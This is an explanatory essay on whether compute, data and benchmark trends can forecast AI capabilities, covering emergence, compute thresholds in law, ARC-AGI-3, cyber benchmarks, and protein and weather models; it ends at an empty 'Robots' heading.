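Reinforcement learning is part of the final training run, but outsiders have trouble measuring it. Most of the work is generating the model's many attempts at each problem, which uses chips less efficiently than pretraining does. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15–35% utilisation for pretraining, compared with 5–20% for reinforcement learning in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix. An analyst who used a pretraining figure for the whole run could overestimate the operations in the reinforcement learning stage several times over.

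Synthetic data also makes it hard to decide which computation counts toward a training run. If a developer uses a large model to write training examples for a small one, the small model benefits from computation that does not appear in its own total. The large model may belong to a competitor. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's claim that the Chinese company MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude models.

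A developer can also improve results after training by letting the model work longer on each answer. OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of several models that do this. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 on the ECI, against 158.7 for the standard version, although their uncertainty ranges overlap. Five of the 13 reasoning models that set a record on the index were Pro versions. If a Pro version and its standard version share a training run, the compute for that run cannot explain the difference in their scores.

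Even a count of all the world's chips can understate growth in how much inference they can run. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that capacity for agentic inference had grown 4.6× in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6×. Agentic inference means running models that carry out tasks in many steps, often with tools. Each unit of nominal computing power could therefore support about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier. Demand appears to be growing even faster, since Epoch AI found in May that the number of tokens users want was rising much faster than supply.

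Denain and Wu compared three companies' spending on compute for research and development with the estimated cost of the final training runs for the models those companies released. Experiments take up most of the spending that doesn't go to final runs.

| Company | Period | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
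| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

OpenAI spent another $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, so final training runs made up only about 7% of all its compute spending. GPT-4.5 probably accounted for most of the spending on final runs. The remaining R&D money paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. Its R&D compute cost about ten times as much as its final runs, a much larger multiple than the 1.2 to 4 that Cottier and colleagues assumed for developing individual models. Some of the difference exists because a company's yearly total includes research for future models.

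The OpenAI figures come from documents the company showed investors in September 2024, so they include projections for the last quarter. Epoch AI also guessed that OpenAI was spreading its $1 billion yearly charge for research compute over two years. The Chinese companies' R&D spending comes from their stock-market filings and is more reliable, but MiniMax's share depends heavily on one uncertain estimate for a video model. All the shares are shares of spending, and chips often sit idle between experiments, so final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of the operations than of the spending.

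Final runs can also grow at a different rate from total compute. If a company triples its R&D compute but halves the share it uses for final runs, those runs grow by only 50%. Dean expected such a shift in the AI 2027 scenario, with training runs taking about 20% of the leading company's compute, experiments 35% and synthetic data another 20%. R&D and inference are also harder to separate when researchers use AI, because their coding agents run on inference compute. Epoch AI estimates that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has recently doubled about every month.

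### Does total compute still lead?

One reply is that forecasters should have been tracking a company's total R&D compute rather than the compute used to train each model. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, but its projected R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. On this view, more compute still produced the better model, mostly through experiments that showed OpenAI how to train it.

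OpenAI's total computing capacity gives the argument some support. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists how much computing the company used at the end of each year, measured in electrical power.

| End of year | OpenAI's capacity | OpenAI's best ECI score so far |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 gigawatts | 126.2 (GPT-4) |
| 2024 | 0.6 gigawatts | 142.7 (o1) |
| 2025 | 1.9 gigawatts | 155.1 (GPT-5.2 Pro) |

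OpenAI's compute capacity roughly tripled each year, and the score rose by 16 points and then 12. But two annual increases are too few to show that the added capacity raised the score, especially since success also brings in customers and OpenAI needs more chips to serve them. The series also starts too late to show whether OpenAI's compute began growing faster before its models began improving faster.

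Data on world chip sales go back a little further. Sales surged in 2023, the year before capabilities accelerated, as one would expect if total compute led progress by about a year. Sales have grown much more slowly since 2024, but the ECI had not slowed by September 2026. Either the delay is longer than a year, the leading companies compensated by taking a larger share of the chips, or something other than compute was sustaining the pace.

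Comparing companies would be a better test than comparing years. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic almost certainly had much less total compute than OpenAI in 2025, yet its Claude Fable 5 took the ECI record in June 2026 by less than a point. This is evidence against the idea that the company with the most compute has the best model. But Anthropic's compute spending has been growing faster, at 4× a year compared with OpenAI's 3×, so growth in compute may still be linked to growth in capability.

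To settle this, analysts would need yearly R&D compute for several companies, separate from the compute used to serve customers. They could then check whether the companies that expanded it fastest improved most over the following year. The forecasts would also have to beat a straight line through past scores, which worked well for GPT-6 Astra. A slowdown in the growth of R&D compute would be especially informative, because if it lasted two years while the ECI kept rising by 14 points a year, it would be hard to argue that compute determined the rate of progress. Denain and Wu hope to get these figures if OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX sell shares to the public, as MiniMax and Z.ai did.

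### Compute thresholds in law

Legislators have also relied on the link between compute and capability. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP counts as posing systemic risk unless its developer can show otherwise. Developers of models in this category must test them and report serious incidents. California's 2025 law on frontier AI and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. The European total includes compute used for synthetic data generation and fine-tuning before release, and California's includes compute used for later reinforcement learning. Neither includes the compute customers use to run the model.

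In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds based on training compute. They argued that compute tends to rise with capability and risk, and that developers and regulators can measure it cheaply, even before training begins. Testing for dangerous capabilities, by contrast, requires a finished model and expert testers. They wanted the threshold only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve closer examination, and did not think it should determine which safety measures a developer must take.

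In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, who then led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, because small models keep outperforming larger ones and developers can add capability after pretraining with little compute. She recommended compute thresholds that move over time and an index that combines compute with other signs of risk. o1-preview appeared a few months later, and reasoning models soon became a strong example of her point.

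DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, falls below both the European and American compute thresholds. DeepSeek built it on DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual formula puts V3's training compute at 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the European threshold. R1 nonetheless scored 139.7 on the ECI, two points above GPT-4.5, which probably exceeded the American threshold. OpenAI's o1 scored higher than either, and Epoch AI's estimates put it below the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

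Later models can be much smaller. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, from April 2026, uses about 3 billion parameters for each token and scored 145. To reach the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in pretraining, it would have needed more than 500 trillion tokens, well above the estimated stock of public human-written text. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored 129 but is over the threshold, having used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. As a first filter, the threshold would flag only the weaker model. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but it needs evidence other than compute to do so.

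Despite these examples, the thresholds are still useful because they identify companies with the resources to build leading models. A company that has trained one model above 10²⁶ FLOP is already known to the regulator when it releases a smaller and better one. The gap matters more for developers that have never exceeded the threshold, including those that build on another developer's model.

Fixed thresholds will also cover more and more models that are no longer near the frontier. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, and its scenarios for 2030 ranged from 61 to 528. The projection counts each large training run once, so DeepSeek-V3 and R1 would count as a single model. A regulator that treated every modified version separately would have many more to examine. Raising the threshold would shorten the list, but it would exempt even more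 small reasoning models than current thresholds do.

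## Can the series say which capability will appear next?

An index such as the ECI combines results from many tasks, so it can rise steadily even though some tasks improve early, some improve late, and some barely improve for years and then improve quickly. A forecaster who correctly expects the index to rise by 14 points next year still doesn't know whether the next model will be able to write a working exploit or plan an experiment. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) compares the problem to weather forecasting, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than the weather on a particular day.

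### Steady loss, sudden arithmetic

GPT-3 is the standard example. OpenAI trained it in several sizes, and Brown and colleagues tested each version on ten kinds of arithmetic problem written in ordinary language. In the main tests, the prompt included a few solved examples (few-shot prompting), and the model received no further training. Ganguli and colleagues report that on three-digit addition, versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters were right less than 1% of the time, compared with 8% for the version with 13 billion parameters and 80% for the one with 175 billion.

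The largest version used about 13 times as much training compute as the 13-billion-parameter version. By Kaplan's power law, that lowers the loss by roughly 12%, as would any other 13-fold increase. Nothing in the compute or the loss indicated that the model would learn to add at this step.

Ganguli's explanation is that any one task is a tiny part of what a language model predicts, so performance on it can change quickly while the overall loss changes slowly. A model may also have a skill that nobody has thought to test, so when a capability "appears" depends partly on when someone tests for it.

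*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, by Jason Wei and colleagues, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. On a chart, performance stays close to chance up to some amount of compute and then rises well above chance. The table gives some of their examples and the compute of the model in which each ability first appeared.

| Ability | Model family | Training compute (FLOP) |
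|---|---|---|
| Recognising toxic comments | Gopher | 1.3 × 10²² |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Answering truthfully on the TruthfulQA test | Gopher | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The last figure is about 190 times the first. At fivefold growth a year, training compute takes more than three years to rise that much, so a forecaster could not have predicted from the growth rate alone which of these abilities would appear in which year. The compute needed for an ability also varies between model families. On one set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 rose above chance at about 2 × 10²² FLOP, but Google's LaMDA needed about 10²³.

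A model's failure at a task can also be misleading, because a larger model may succeed. GPT-3 did no better than chance on the word-meaning test when the prompt contained a single example. Brown and colleagues suggested that GPT-3's design might be the reason and proposed training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM, trained with about eight times as much compute as GPT-3, later scored above chance without that change.

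### Do the jumps come from the scoring?

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that researchers had created many of these jumps by the way they scored the answers. If a model must get all L steps of a task right to earn any credit, and gets each one right with probability p, then

chance of success ≈ p^L

If a model must get ten independent steps right to complete a task, raising its accuracy on each step from 80% to 95% lifts its success rate from about 11% to 60%. At 60% accuracy per step, the success rate is only 0.6%. The model would more often than not fail every question on a 100-question test, and so seem to have no ability, even though it was already getting most steps right.

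In "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?", Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether sudden jumps in ability come from the way answers are scored. They took GPT-3 family outputs on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition and counted the wrong tokens instead of marking the whole answer right or wrong. The sudden improvement became gradual. When they kept the original scoring but used many more questions, even the smaller models did better than chance. They also looked at BIG-Bench, a set of more than 200 tasks, and found that over 92% of the abilities Jason Wei had labelled emergent appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only when the model's most probable option is the correct one. Finally, they produced artificial "emergence" in image models by scoring them against an arbitrary cutoff.

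This is strong evidence that scoring can create a jump, but weaker evidence that it explains every jump. The GPT-3 experiment covered only four model sizes, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, so it can't show whether the improvement between those two was gradual.

All-or-nothing scoring seems to have exaggerated an already steep improvement in addition across versions of GPT-3. If a sum counts as correct only when all three digits are right, and the model gets each digit right with the same probability, a score of 8% implies that it gets 43% of digits right, and a score of 80% implies 93%. Versions scoring below 1% would get fewer than 22% of digits right, compared with about 10% from guessing. This calculation is crude because errors in neighbouring digits are related.

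Wei and colleagues had considered the scoring explanation a year earlier and found it incomplete. It doesn't explain why the model suddenly gets better at the individual steps, and some of their examples were classification tasks, which have no series of steps. They also found that on six BIG-Bench tasks the loss was already falling while the scores were still near chance, but they couldn't use this hidden progress to predict when the scores would rise.

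Later work found sudden jumps even with continuous measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored models on MMLU and C-Eval by the probability they gave the right answer, and by the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth. Both measures began improving only once pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts much of Schaeffer's criticism but also reports discontinuous changes in small models under continuous measures. Schaeffer and his coauthors argued that some reported cases of emergence were mirages, not that emergence was impossible, and *Agentic Large Language Models* still describes the question as contested.

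A forecaster can use Schaeffer's argument without settling the dispute. If a task divides into steps, measuring success on each step can reveal progress that the final score does not show. But someone has to choose the task and identify the steps beforehand, and partial success may not matter to the people affected, as when a program completes only nine of the ten steps needed to break into a computer.

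### Multiple-choice tests

Gradual scoring turned out to help less on multiple-choice questions. A year after the mirage paper, the same three researchers and others published *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, which traced the problem to the probabilities that models assign to the wrong answers. They used five model families and twelve benchmarks, and calculated for each question how closely the models' results followed their training compute.

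ARC Challenge is a set of school science questions, unrelated to the ARC-AGI tests below. For about 90% of the questions, the probability that a model gave the right answer, out of everything it could have written, had a correlation with compute above 0.75. When the probability was calculated among only the listed options, the correlation was that high for about 40% of the questions. Scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the relationship further.

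Using the Brier score did not restore the lost predictability, because the score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. The effects of those probabilities do not cancel out over a large test. The study does not establish whether anyone can reliably predict how the probability of each wrong option will change on each question.

### Fine-tuning a weaker model

Another approach is to train a weaker model specifically on the task and see whether the skill appears early. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, developed a way to turn this into a forecast. They describe the jump with a line that is flat and then bends upwards:

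score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

Here L is the model's pretraining loss, B is the score from guessing, E is the loss at which the skill appears, and A is how quickly the score improves afterwards. A model with a loss above E only guesses. Fine-tuning raises E, so weaker models can do the task, and more fine-tuning examples raise it further. Snell and colleagues fitted this relationship with

E = k × (log D)^α + C

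where D is the number of fine-tuning examples and k, α and C are constants. They then reduced D to the handful of examples in a normal prompt, which gave a prediction of when an ordinary model would acquire the skill.

They tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models. They fitted the formula to versions of the 3-billion-parameter model saved during training, nearly all of which still scored close to chance, and compared the predictions with the results of the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. For each successful prediction, the table shows how much more compute the first model with the skill needed than the models used to predict it. The last column converts that gap to the time it would take to close if compute grew fivefold a year.

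| Benchmark | Subject | Lead in compute | Equivalent lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | exam questions | 4.3× | 11 months |
| GSM8K | school mathematics | 3.9× | 10 months |
| CoLA | grammatical sentences | 2.3× | 6 months |
| CommonsenseQA | everyday knowledge | 1.9× | 5 months |

A warning of five to eleven months would be useful, but the tests covered skills that larger models were already known to have. Snell and colleagues counted a prediction as successful if it was within 0.1 of the true loss threshold. By the conversion they used for Meta's LLaMA 2 models, an error of 0.1 corresponds to a nearly threefold difference in parameters, about as large as the lead. When all the 3-billion-parameter models were included, the predictions were often much closer.

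"Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning" makes one prediction about a skill that no LLaMA 2 model yet had. The 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 solved 0.16% of problems on APPS, a difficult programming benchmark. The paper predicts that a larger version trained on the same data would begin to succeed at around 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. Meta never released such a model, so nobody can check the prediction.

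The experiments also show why compute alone can't predict when a skill will appear. The second version of OpenLLaMA differed from the first only in its training data, but it acquired the skills measured by MMLU and CommonsenseQA at a higher loss on the same reference text. The fine-tuning method correctly predicted which version would acquire the MMLU skills at a higher loss. But it requires access to the model and suitable practice examples, and Snell and colleagues warn that it may work less well for AI agents, which have to combine many skills. It also works only for skills that someone has already named and built a test for, so it can't be used to identify which skills to worry about.

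### Waiting for the first successes

A more cautious forecaster waits until models begin to succeed at a task, then extrapolates. Models had already begun to succeed at coding when OpenAI predicted GPT-4's results on it from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. Snell and colleagues contrast that thousandfold lead in compute with their own lead of about fourfold for tasks where models are still guessing.

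The first real successes are hard to tell from luck. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) introduced a set of visual puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples. It treats scores below 5% as mostly noise. In May 2025 the best systems scored 3%, so anyone using that threshold would have made no forecast. The threshold prevents false alarms, but the warning may come very late if models go from 5% to a high score within a few months.

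### Ordering tasks by human time

METR's time horizon suggests the order in which new skills will appear, since models should manage tasks that take people an hour before tasks that take a day. GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes would have to grow 3.5-fold to reach an eight-hour working day. That would take about 13 months if the horizon doubles every seven months, or about seven months if it doubles every four. The forecast covers any software task of that length, so forecasters can make it before a model first succeeds at a particular one.

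The time that tasks take people gives only an approximate order in which models will become able to do them. GPT-5 always completed some tasks and always failed others that took people about as long, so a task's difficulty for the model also depended on something important that human time doesn't measure.

Within a single kind of task, human solving time can be a good guide to what AI will solve first. People need about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds for an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. In May 2025, OpenAI's o3 at its medium setting scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 and 3% on ARC-AGI-2. Solving time is a much less reliable guide across different kinds of task, as the next benchmark in the series showed.

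### ARC-AGI-3 in 2026

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, presents small turn-based games without instructions. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and has to work out the controls, rules and goal by trial and error. Ten members of the public attempted each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed. People finish most of the games within a few minutes.

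When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March, the best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that shows the game to the model and passes the model's moves back to the game.

A forecast based on task length would have been wrong here. In August 2025, GPT-5 could already complete many two-hour software tasks, yet seven months later the strongest models failed at games that take people minutes. A forecaster who applied METR's time horizon to all kinds of work would have expected the games to be easy for models well before the games were released.

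The scoring made the rise look sharper. For each level a model completes, its score is

(human actions ÷ model's actions)²

A model that needs twice as many actions as a person gets 25% for the level, and one that needs four times as many gets about 6%. Later levels also count for more. But the scoring rule can't explain the whole jump. The foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions, so any completed level earns at least about 4%. To average 0.50%, Opus 4.6 must have failed at least seven-eighths of the levels, by weight. By September, Astra was completing many levels that earlier models couldn't.

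The scores of OpenAI's models left little time to react. GPT-5.4 scored 0.2% in March. GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 7.8% on the Standard harness, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, and its low results were known by late July. If the 5% rule from ARC-AGI-2 also applies to this benchmark, Sol was the first of these three models to give a usable signal. Astra's 62.7% followed within a couple of months, and no one could have predicted a score that high from a single result above the threshold.

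Compute series would have helped even less. OpenAI has not published Astra's training compute, and at the usual fivefold growth a year, the largest training runs grow only about 2.2-fold in six months. ARC-AGI-1 is a similar case. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that scores stayed below 20% for about five years, until 2024. At the measured growth rate of 4.2× a year, training compute among the top ten models would have risen more than a thousandfold in that time. ARC Prize attributes language models' later progress on the puzzles to reasoning at the time of use, and notes that models without it still did poorly in March 2026.

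When a skill appears can also depend on the software around the model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model got past the first level on the official harness. Sol completed all six levels once OpenAI's software let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. Astra's score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% with a harness that has similar features. TNW reports that Astra scored 96.7% with this harness even with reasoning effort set to none. None of these gains required additional training compute.

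But specialised software does not always help. In ARC Prize's tests, a harness built by outside researchers raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game and left it at 0% on another. ARC Prize's official leaderboard therefore excludes results from harnesses designed for the benchmark. ARC Prize also suspects that developers' models had learned from many puzzles resembling those in ARC-AGI-1 and 2. If Astra's developers trained it on similar games, some of the improvement may reflect practice with the format. There is no public evidence that they did. ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, called the result "a meaningful step change" in comments published by OpenAI.

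### Cyber tasks

Models had been making measurable progress in computer security for some time, so forecasters had a trend to extend, but extending it gave forecasts that were too low. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that they exceeded its trend on cyber tasks in 2026.

OpenAI's figures for two successive models show how much the answer depends on the test. The developer Simon Willison lists the figures in his account of Astra's release.

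| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitGym | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 7.8% | 62.7% |

The difference in training compute between the two models, whatever its size, is the same in every row, but the gains range from 12 to 55 percentage points. ExploitBench scores can't exceed 100%, so its gain may understate the improvement. Sol already scored well above zero on both security tests, so a forecaster could reasonably have expected the next model to do better. But predicting that it would solve all of one test and less than half of the other would have required detailed knowledge of the tasks, which no series on compute, data or spending contains.

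## Can the series say in which field progress will come?

Some analysts have split the compute series by field, as Sevilla and colleagues did for systems from 2009 to 2022. This makes it possible to check whether results followed in the fields where compute grew fastest.

| Field | Systems | Compute at end of period (FLOP) | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 25 | 6 × 10²¹ | 6.0 months | 5.1–7.4 |
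| Language | 36 | 2 × 10²³ | 4.8 months | 4.1–6.2 |
| Games | 13 | 2 × 10²³ | 4.5 months | no consistent trend |
| Other | 19 | 7 × 10²¹ | 6.8 months | 5.8–8.2 |

At these rates, compute grows 32-fold in two years in language and 16-fold in vision. But the uncertainty intervals overlap, so the true rates may have been the same. For games, the interval is so wide that it includes no growth. Sevilla and colleagues suggest this could be because they had too few systems, because each game may be a separate field, or because nobody was steadily scaling up game-playing systems.

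The series is an uncertain guide to which field will progress. The rise of language models is consistent with it. By the end of the period, language systems had reached about 30 times as much compute as vision systems, and hundreds of millions of people were using language models soon after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. But game-playing systems had reached as much compute as language models and had little effect outside games. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because developers may have put more compute into language after GPT-2 and GPT-3 showed what larger language models could do.

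Robotics, driving and speech have no rows of their own because the table groups fields with fewer than ten systems under "other". The comparison therefore works only for fields where researchers have already built several milestone systems, although an early warning would be most useful in fields where they haven't.

### Chess, weather and oil wells

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, compared computing power with results in five fields, in some cases over more than four decades. For each field they fitted a straight line:

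performance = a + b × log₁₀(computing power)

Here a is a constant and b is the gain from ten times as much computing power. The table shows what was measured and how well each line fitted (R²).

| Field | Measure of computing power | Measure of performance | Gain from 10× | R² | Growth in computing power per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | positions examined per second | Elo rating | 242 points | 88% | 38% |
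| Go | operations per second | Elo rating | 246 points | 49% | 95% |
| Weather | capacity of the US weather agency's computers | error in temperature forecasts 3–7 days ahead | about 0.3°F less error | 73–94% | 51% |
| Protein folding | processors × speed × time | match with the real structure, from 0 to 100 | 6.7 points | 87% | 145% |
| Oil exploration | capacity of BP's computers | success rate of exploratory offshore wells | 43 percentage points | 85% | 70% |

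In the Elo rating system, a player with a 242-point lead has an expected score of about 80% against the weaker player. Most of these figures describe the computer a program runs on, so they are closer to inference compute than to training compute. Many of the chess programs had no training run.

Thompson and colleagues conclude that computing power explains between 49% and 94% of the improvement. But computing power and performance both rose steadily for decades, so a good fit alone is weak evidence that one caused the other. They respond that engineers in these fields have established the cause by experiment. For example, the US weather agency, NOAA, can let a one-hour calculation run for two hours to see whether the forecast improves before it pays for a faster computer. This is good evidence that more computing power improves forecasts, but it doesn't show that computing power caused 94%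 of the gain.

The percentages attributed to computing power are probably too high, as the example of chess shows. Thompson and colleagues attribute 12% of the variation to everything else, including better algorithms. But they also cite a study which found that a modern chess program could have matched Garry Kasparov, then world champion, on an ordinary computer from 1994. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, needed a supercomputer that examined 200 million positions a second. Better programs have evidently replaced a great deal of hardware, yet much of their contribution is counted under computing power. Thompson and colleagues partly concede this when they say that their figure for computing power implicitly includes the algorithms needed to use the extra power.

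In Go, where the fit is weakest, a new search method made programs much stronger in 2006. Nobody could have predicted that from a chart of the computers used for Go.

The protein result rests on five models. Thompson and colleagues went through about 200 papers from CASP, a regular contest in predicting protein structures, but almost none reported the computing power used. With so few models, the 95% interval for the gain from ten times the compute runs from about 2 to 11 points. The year accounted for only 16% of the variation in computing power, so even if compute largely determined the score, nobody could have used past growth to predict when a very large protein model would arrive.

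The oil result comes from BP alone, because the data for three other companies were too sparse or erratic. The paper also estimates that BP's success rate falls by 14 percentage points a year at constant computing power, as the easier sites run out. Growth of 70% a year in computing power would add about 10 points a year. Together these figures imply a net fall of 4 points a year, or more than 80 points over two decades. That is hard to believe, so at least one of the two estimates is probably wrong.

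Even if all five estimates were right, they would not show where progress matters most. Computing power grew more in Go than in oil exploration or weather forecasting. Ten times the computing power improves weather forecasts by only a third of a degree, but Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that forecasts are worth $31.5 billion a year to the US economy. An Elo point in Go has no comparable value, and the computing figures don't capture that difference.

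### Do breakthroughs follow datasets?

Alexander Wissner-Gross, a physicist and computer scientist, suggested watching data instead. In *Datasets Over Algorithms*, a short 2016 essay on the website Edge, he listed six advances in AI and looked up when the main dataset and main algorithm behind each became available.

| Advance | Year | Dataset | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level recognition of text read aloud | 1994 | 1991 | 1984 |
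| Deep Blue's defeat of Kasparov | 1997 | 1991 | 1983 |
| Google's translation from Arabic and Chinese | 2005 | 2005 | 1988 |
| IBM Watson's win at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* | 2011 | 2010 | 1991 |
| Near-human image classification by Google's GoogLeNet | 2014 | 2010 | 1989 |
| DeepMind's system for playing Atari games | 2015 | 2013 | 1992 |

On average, each advance came 18 years after the algorithm it used, but less than three years after the dataset it used. Wissner-Gross suggested that a lack of good training data may have held AI back more than a lack of algorithms. If so, a major new dataset would be a sign that its field will progress within a few years.

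Six cases are too few to estimate the average delay between a dataset and a breakthrough precisely. Even if they were a random sample, the average could be anywhere from about five months to five years. They were not random, because Wissner-Gross started from breakthroughs and worked backwards. His list includes no dataset that failed to produce one, so it cannot be used to estimate how likely a breakthrough is once a dataset exists.

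The average delay also depends on how the datasets are dated. Watson drew on Wikipedia and other collections, which Wissner-Gross dated to their 2010 update. Counting from Wikipedia's launch in 2001 instead would raise the average from 2.7 to 4.2 years. Google collected its text in the same year as its translation result, so that dataset would have given outsiders no warning.

Deep Blue is evidence for both theories. Wissner-Gross credits a collection of 700,000 grandmaster games, whereas Thompson and colleagues quote the Deep Blue team as expecting a machine ten times as fast to gain 200 Elo points. The team was clearly counting on computing power, although it also used the games.

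Wissner-Gross's idea is still useful in a weaker form. If a method needs examples to learn from and a field has none, progress there is unlikely until someone collects them. A forecaster can therefore rule out some fields for now, which is easier than predicting which of the others will advance.

### AlphaFold 2

A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. In late 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won the CASP contest with predictions of protein shapes that were often about as accurate as laboratory measurements.

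The developers' paper, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021), gives enough detail to estimate the training compute from the hardware. Training took about 11 days on 128 TPU v3 cores, or 64 chips, each with a peak speed of 123 trillion operations per second. At 40% utilisation:

64 × 1.23 × 10¹⁴ × 950,400 seconds × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10²¹ FLOP

This is about 1% of the compute used for GPT-3, which OpenAI had released a few months earlier. The largest protein run in Thompson and colleagues' data, at 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, is probably also AlphaFold 2. Their figure is higher partly because they assume that chips always run at full speed. Even so, it is only 4% of GPT-3's compute, and a chart of the largest training runs would not have shown that the most celebrated result in AI for science was coming.

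The data were a better sign that progress would come in protein folding. AlphaFold 2 learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that biologists had been building since 1971. By 2020 it held roughly 170,000 structures, many of which had taken months or years of laboratory work. The CASP competition had also been testing predictions on unpublished structures since 1994, so everyone could see how good the best methods were. A careful observer could have seen that protein folding was a promising field long before AlphaFold.

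Picking the year would have been much harder. Counting three years from the archive's opening gives 1974, when it held only a handful of structures. Counting from when it passed 100,000 structures gives 2017, which is closer to AlphaFold 2's arrival in 2020, but nobody had a reason beforehand to choose that threshold. AlphaFold 2 relies heavily on attention, a way for a network to weigh how different parts of its input relate to one another, and the Transformer design that made attention central dates from 2017. The dataset was therefore decades old and the key design only three years old, the reverse of Wissner-Gross's pattern.

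Biology models still use relatively little compute. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. Only a small share have training compute estimates, which range from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁴ FLOP. The largest estimate is about 1/500 of the compute used to train Grok 4. Epoch AI thinks the quality and availability of data limit these models more than compute does.

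The database also shows how closely researchers follow the available data. The Protein Data Bank is the most widely used source, used by 159 of the 1,009 models whose training data are known. UniProt, a collection of protein sequences, comes next with 93. Nearly half of all the models are for protein engineering or for designing small molecules, such as potential drugs. But the number of models measures how much work researchers are doing, not how well it is going. Epoch AI also knows little about the models that drug companies keep private, which may include some of the most useful ones.

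### Weather models

To make a conventional weather forecast, a computer divides the atmosphere into boxes and solves the equations of physics for each one. Doubling the resolution takes about eight times as much computation. According to Thompson and colleagues, the average error in NOAA's three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017. By their fitted line, reducing the error by another degree would require about 1,000 times as much computing power, or 17 years of growth at the past rate.

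In 2022 and 2023, several groups instead trained neural networks on records of past weather. Google DeepMind's GraphCast beat the leading conventional system, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on about 90% of the measures its developers tested. It could produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single chip. Training took about four weeks on 32 TPU v4 chips, each with a peak speed of 275 trillion operations per second. At 40% utilisation, that is about 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 0.04% of GPT-4's estimated compute.

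For decades, computing power closely tracked the accuracy of weather forecasts, with an R² of up to 94%. But that correlation was for one forecasting method, and it could not be used to predict when another method would deliver similar accuracy with a tiny fraction of the computation per forecast. The European Centre now runs its own AI model every day alongside its conventional one.

Weather forecasting fits Wissner-Gross's rule quite well. GraphCast learned from 39 years of ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's past weather. The European Centre had released most of it by 2019, about three years before the first strong AI weather models. But an earlier, coarser reconstruction had been available for about a decade by then, so the delay again depends on the choice of dataset.

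ERA5 is partly synthetic, because the European Centre produced it by combining old observations with its own physical weather model on a supercomputer. None of that computation appears in GraphCast's training compute.

### Robots

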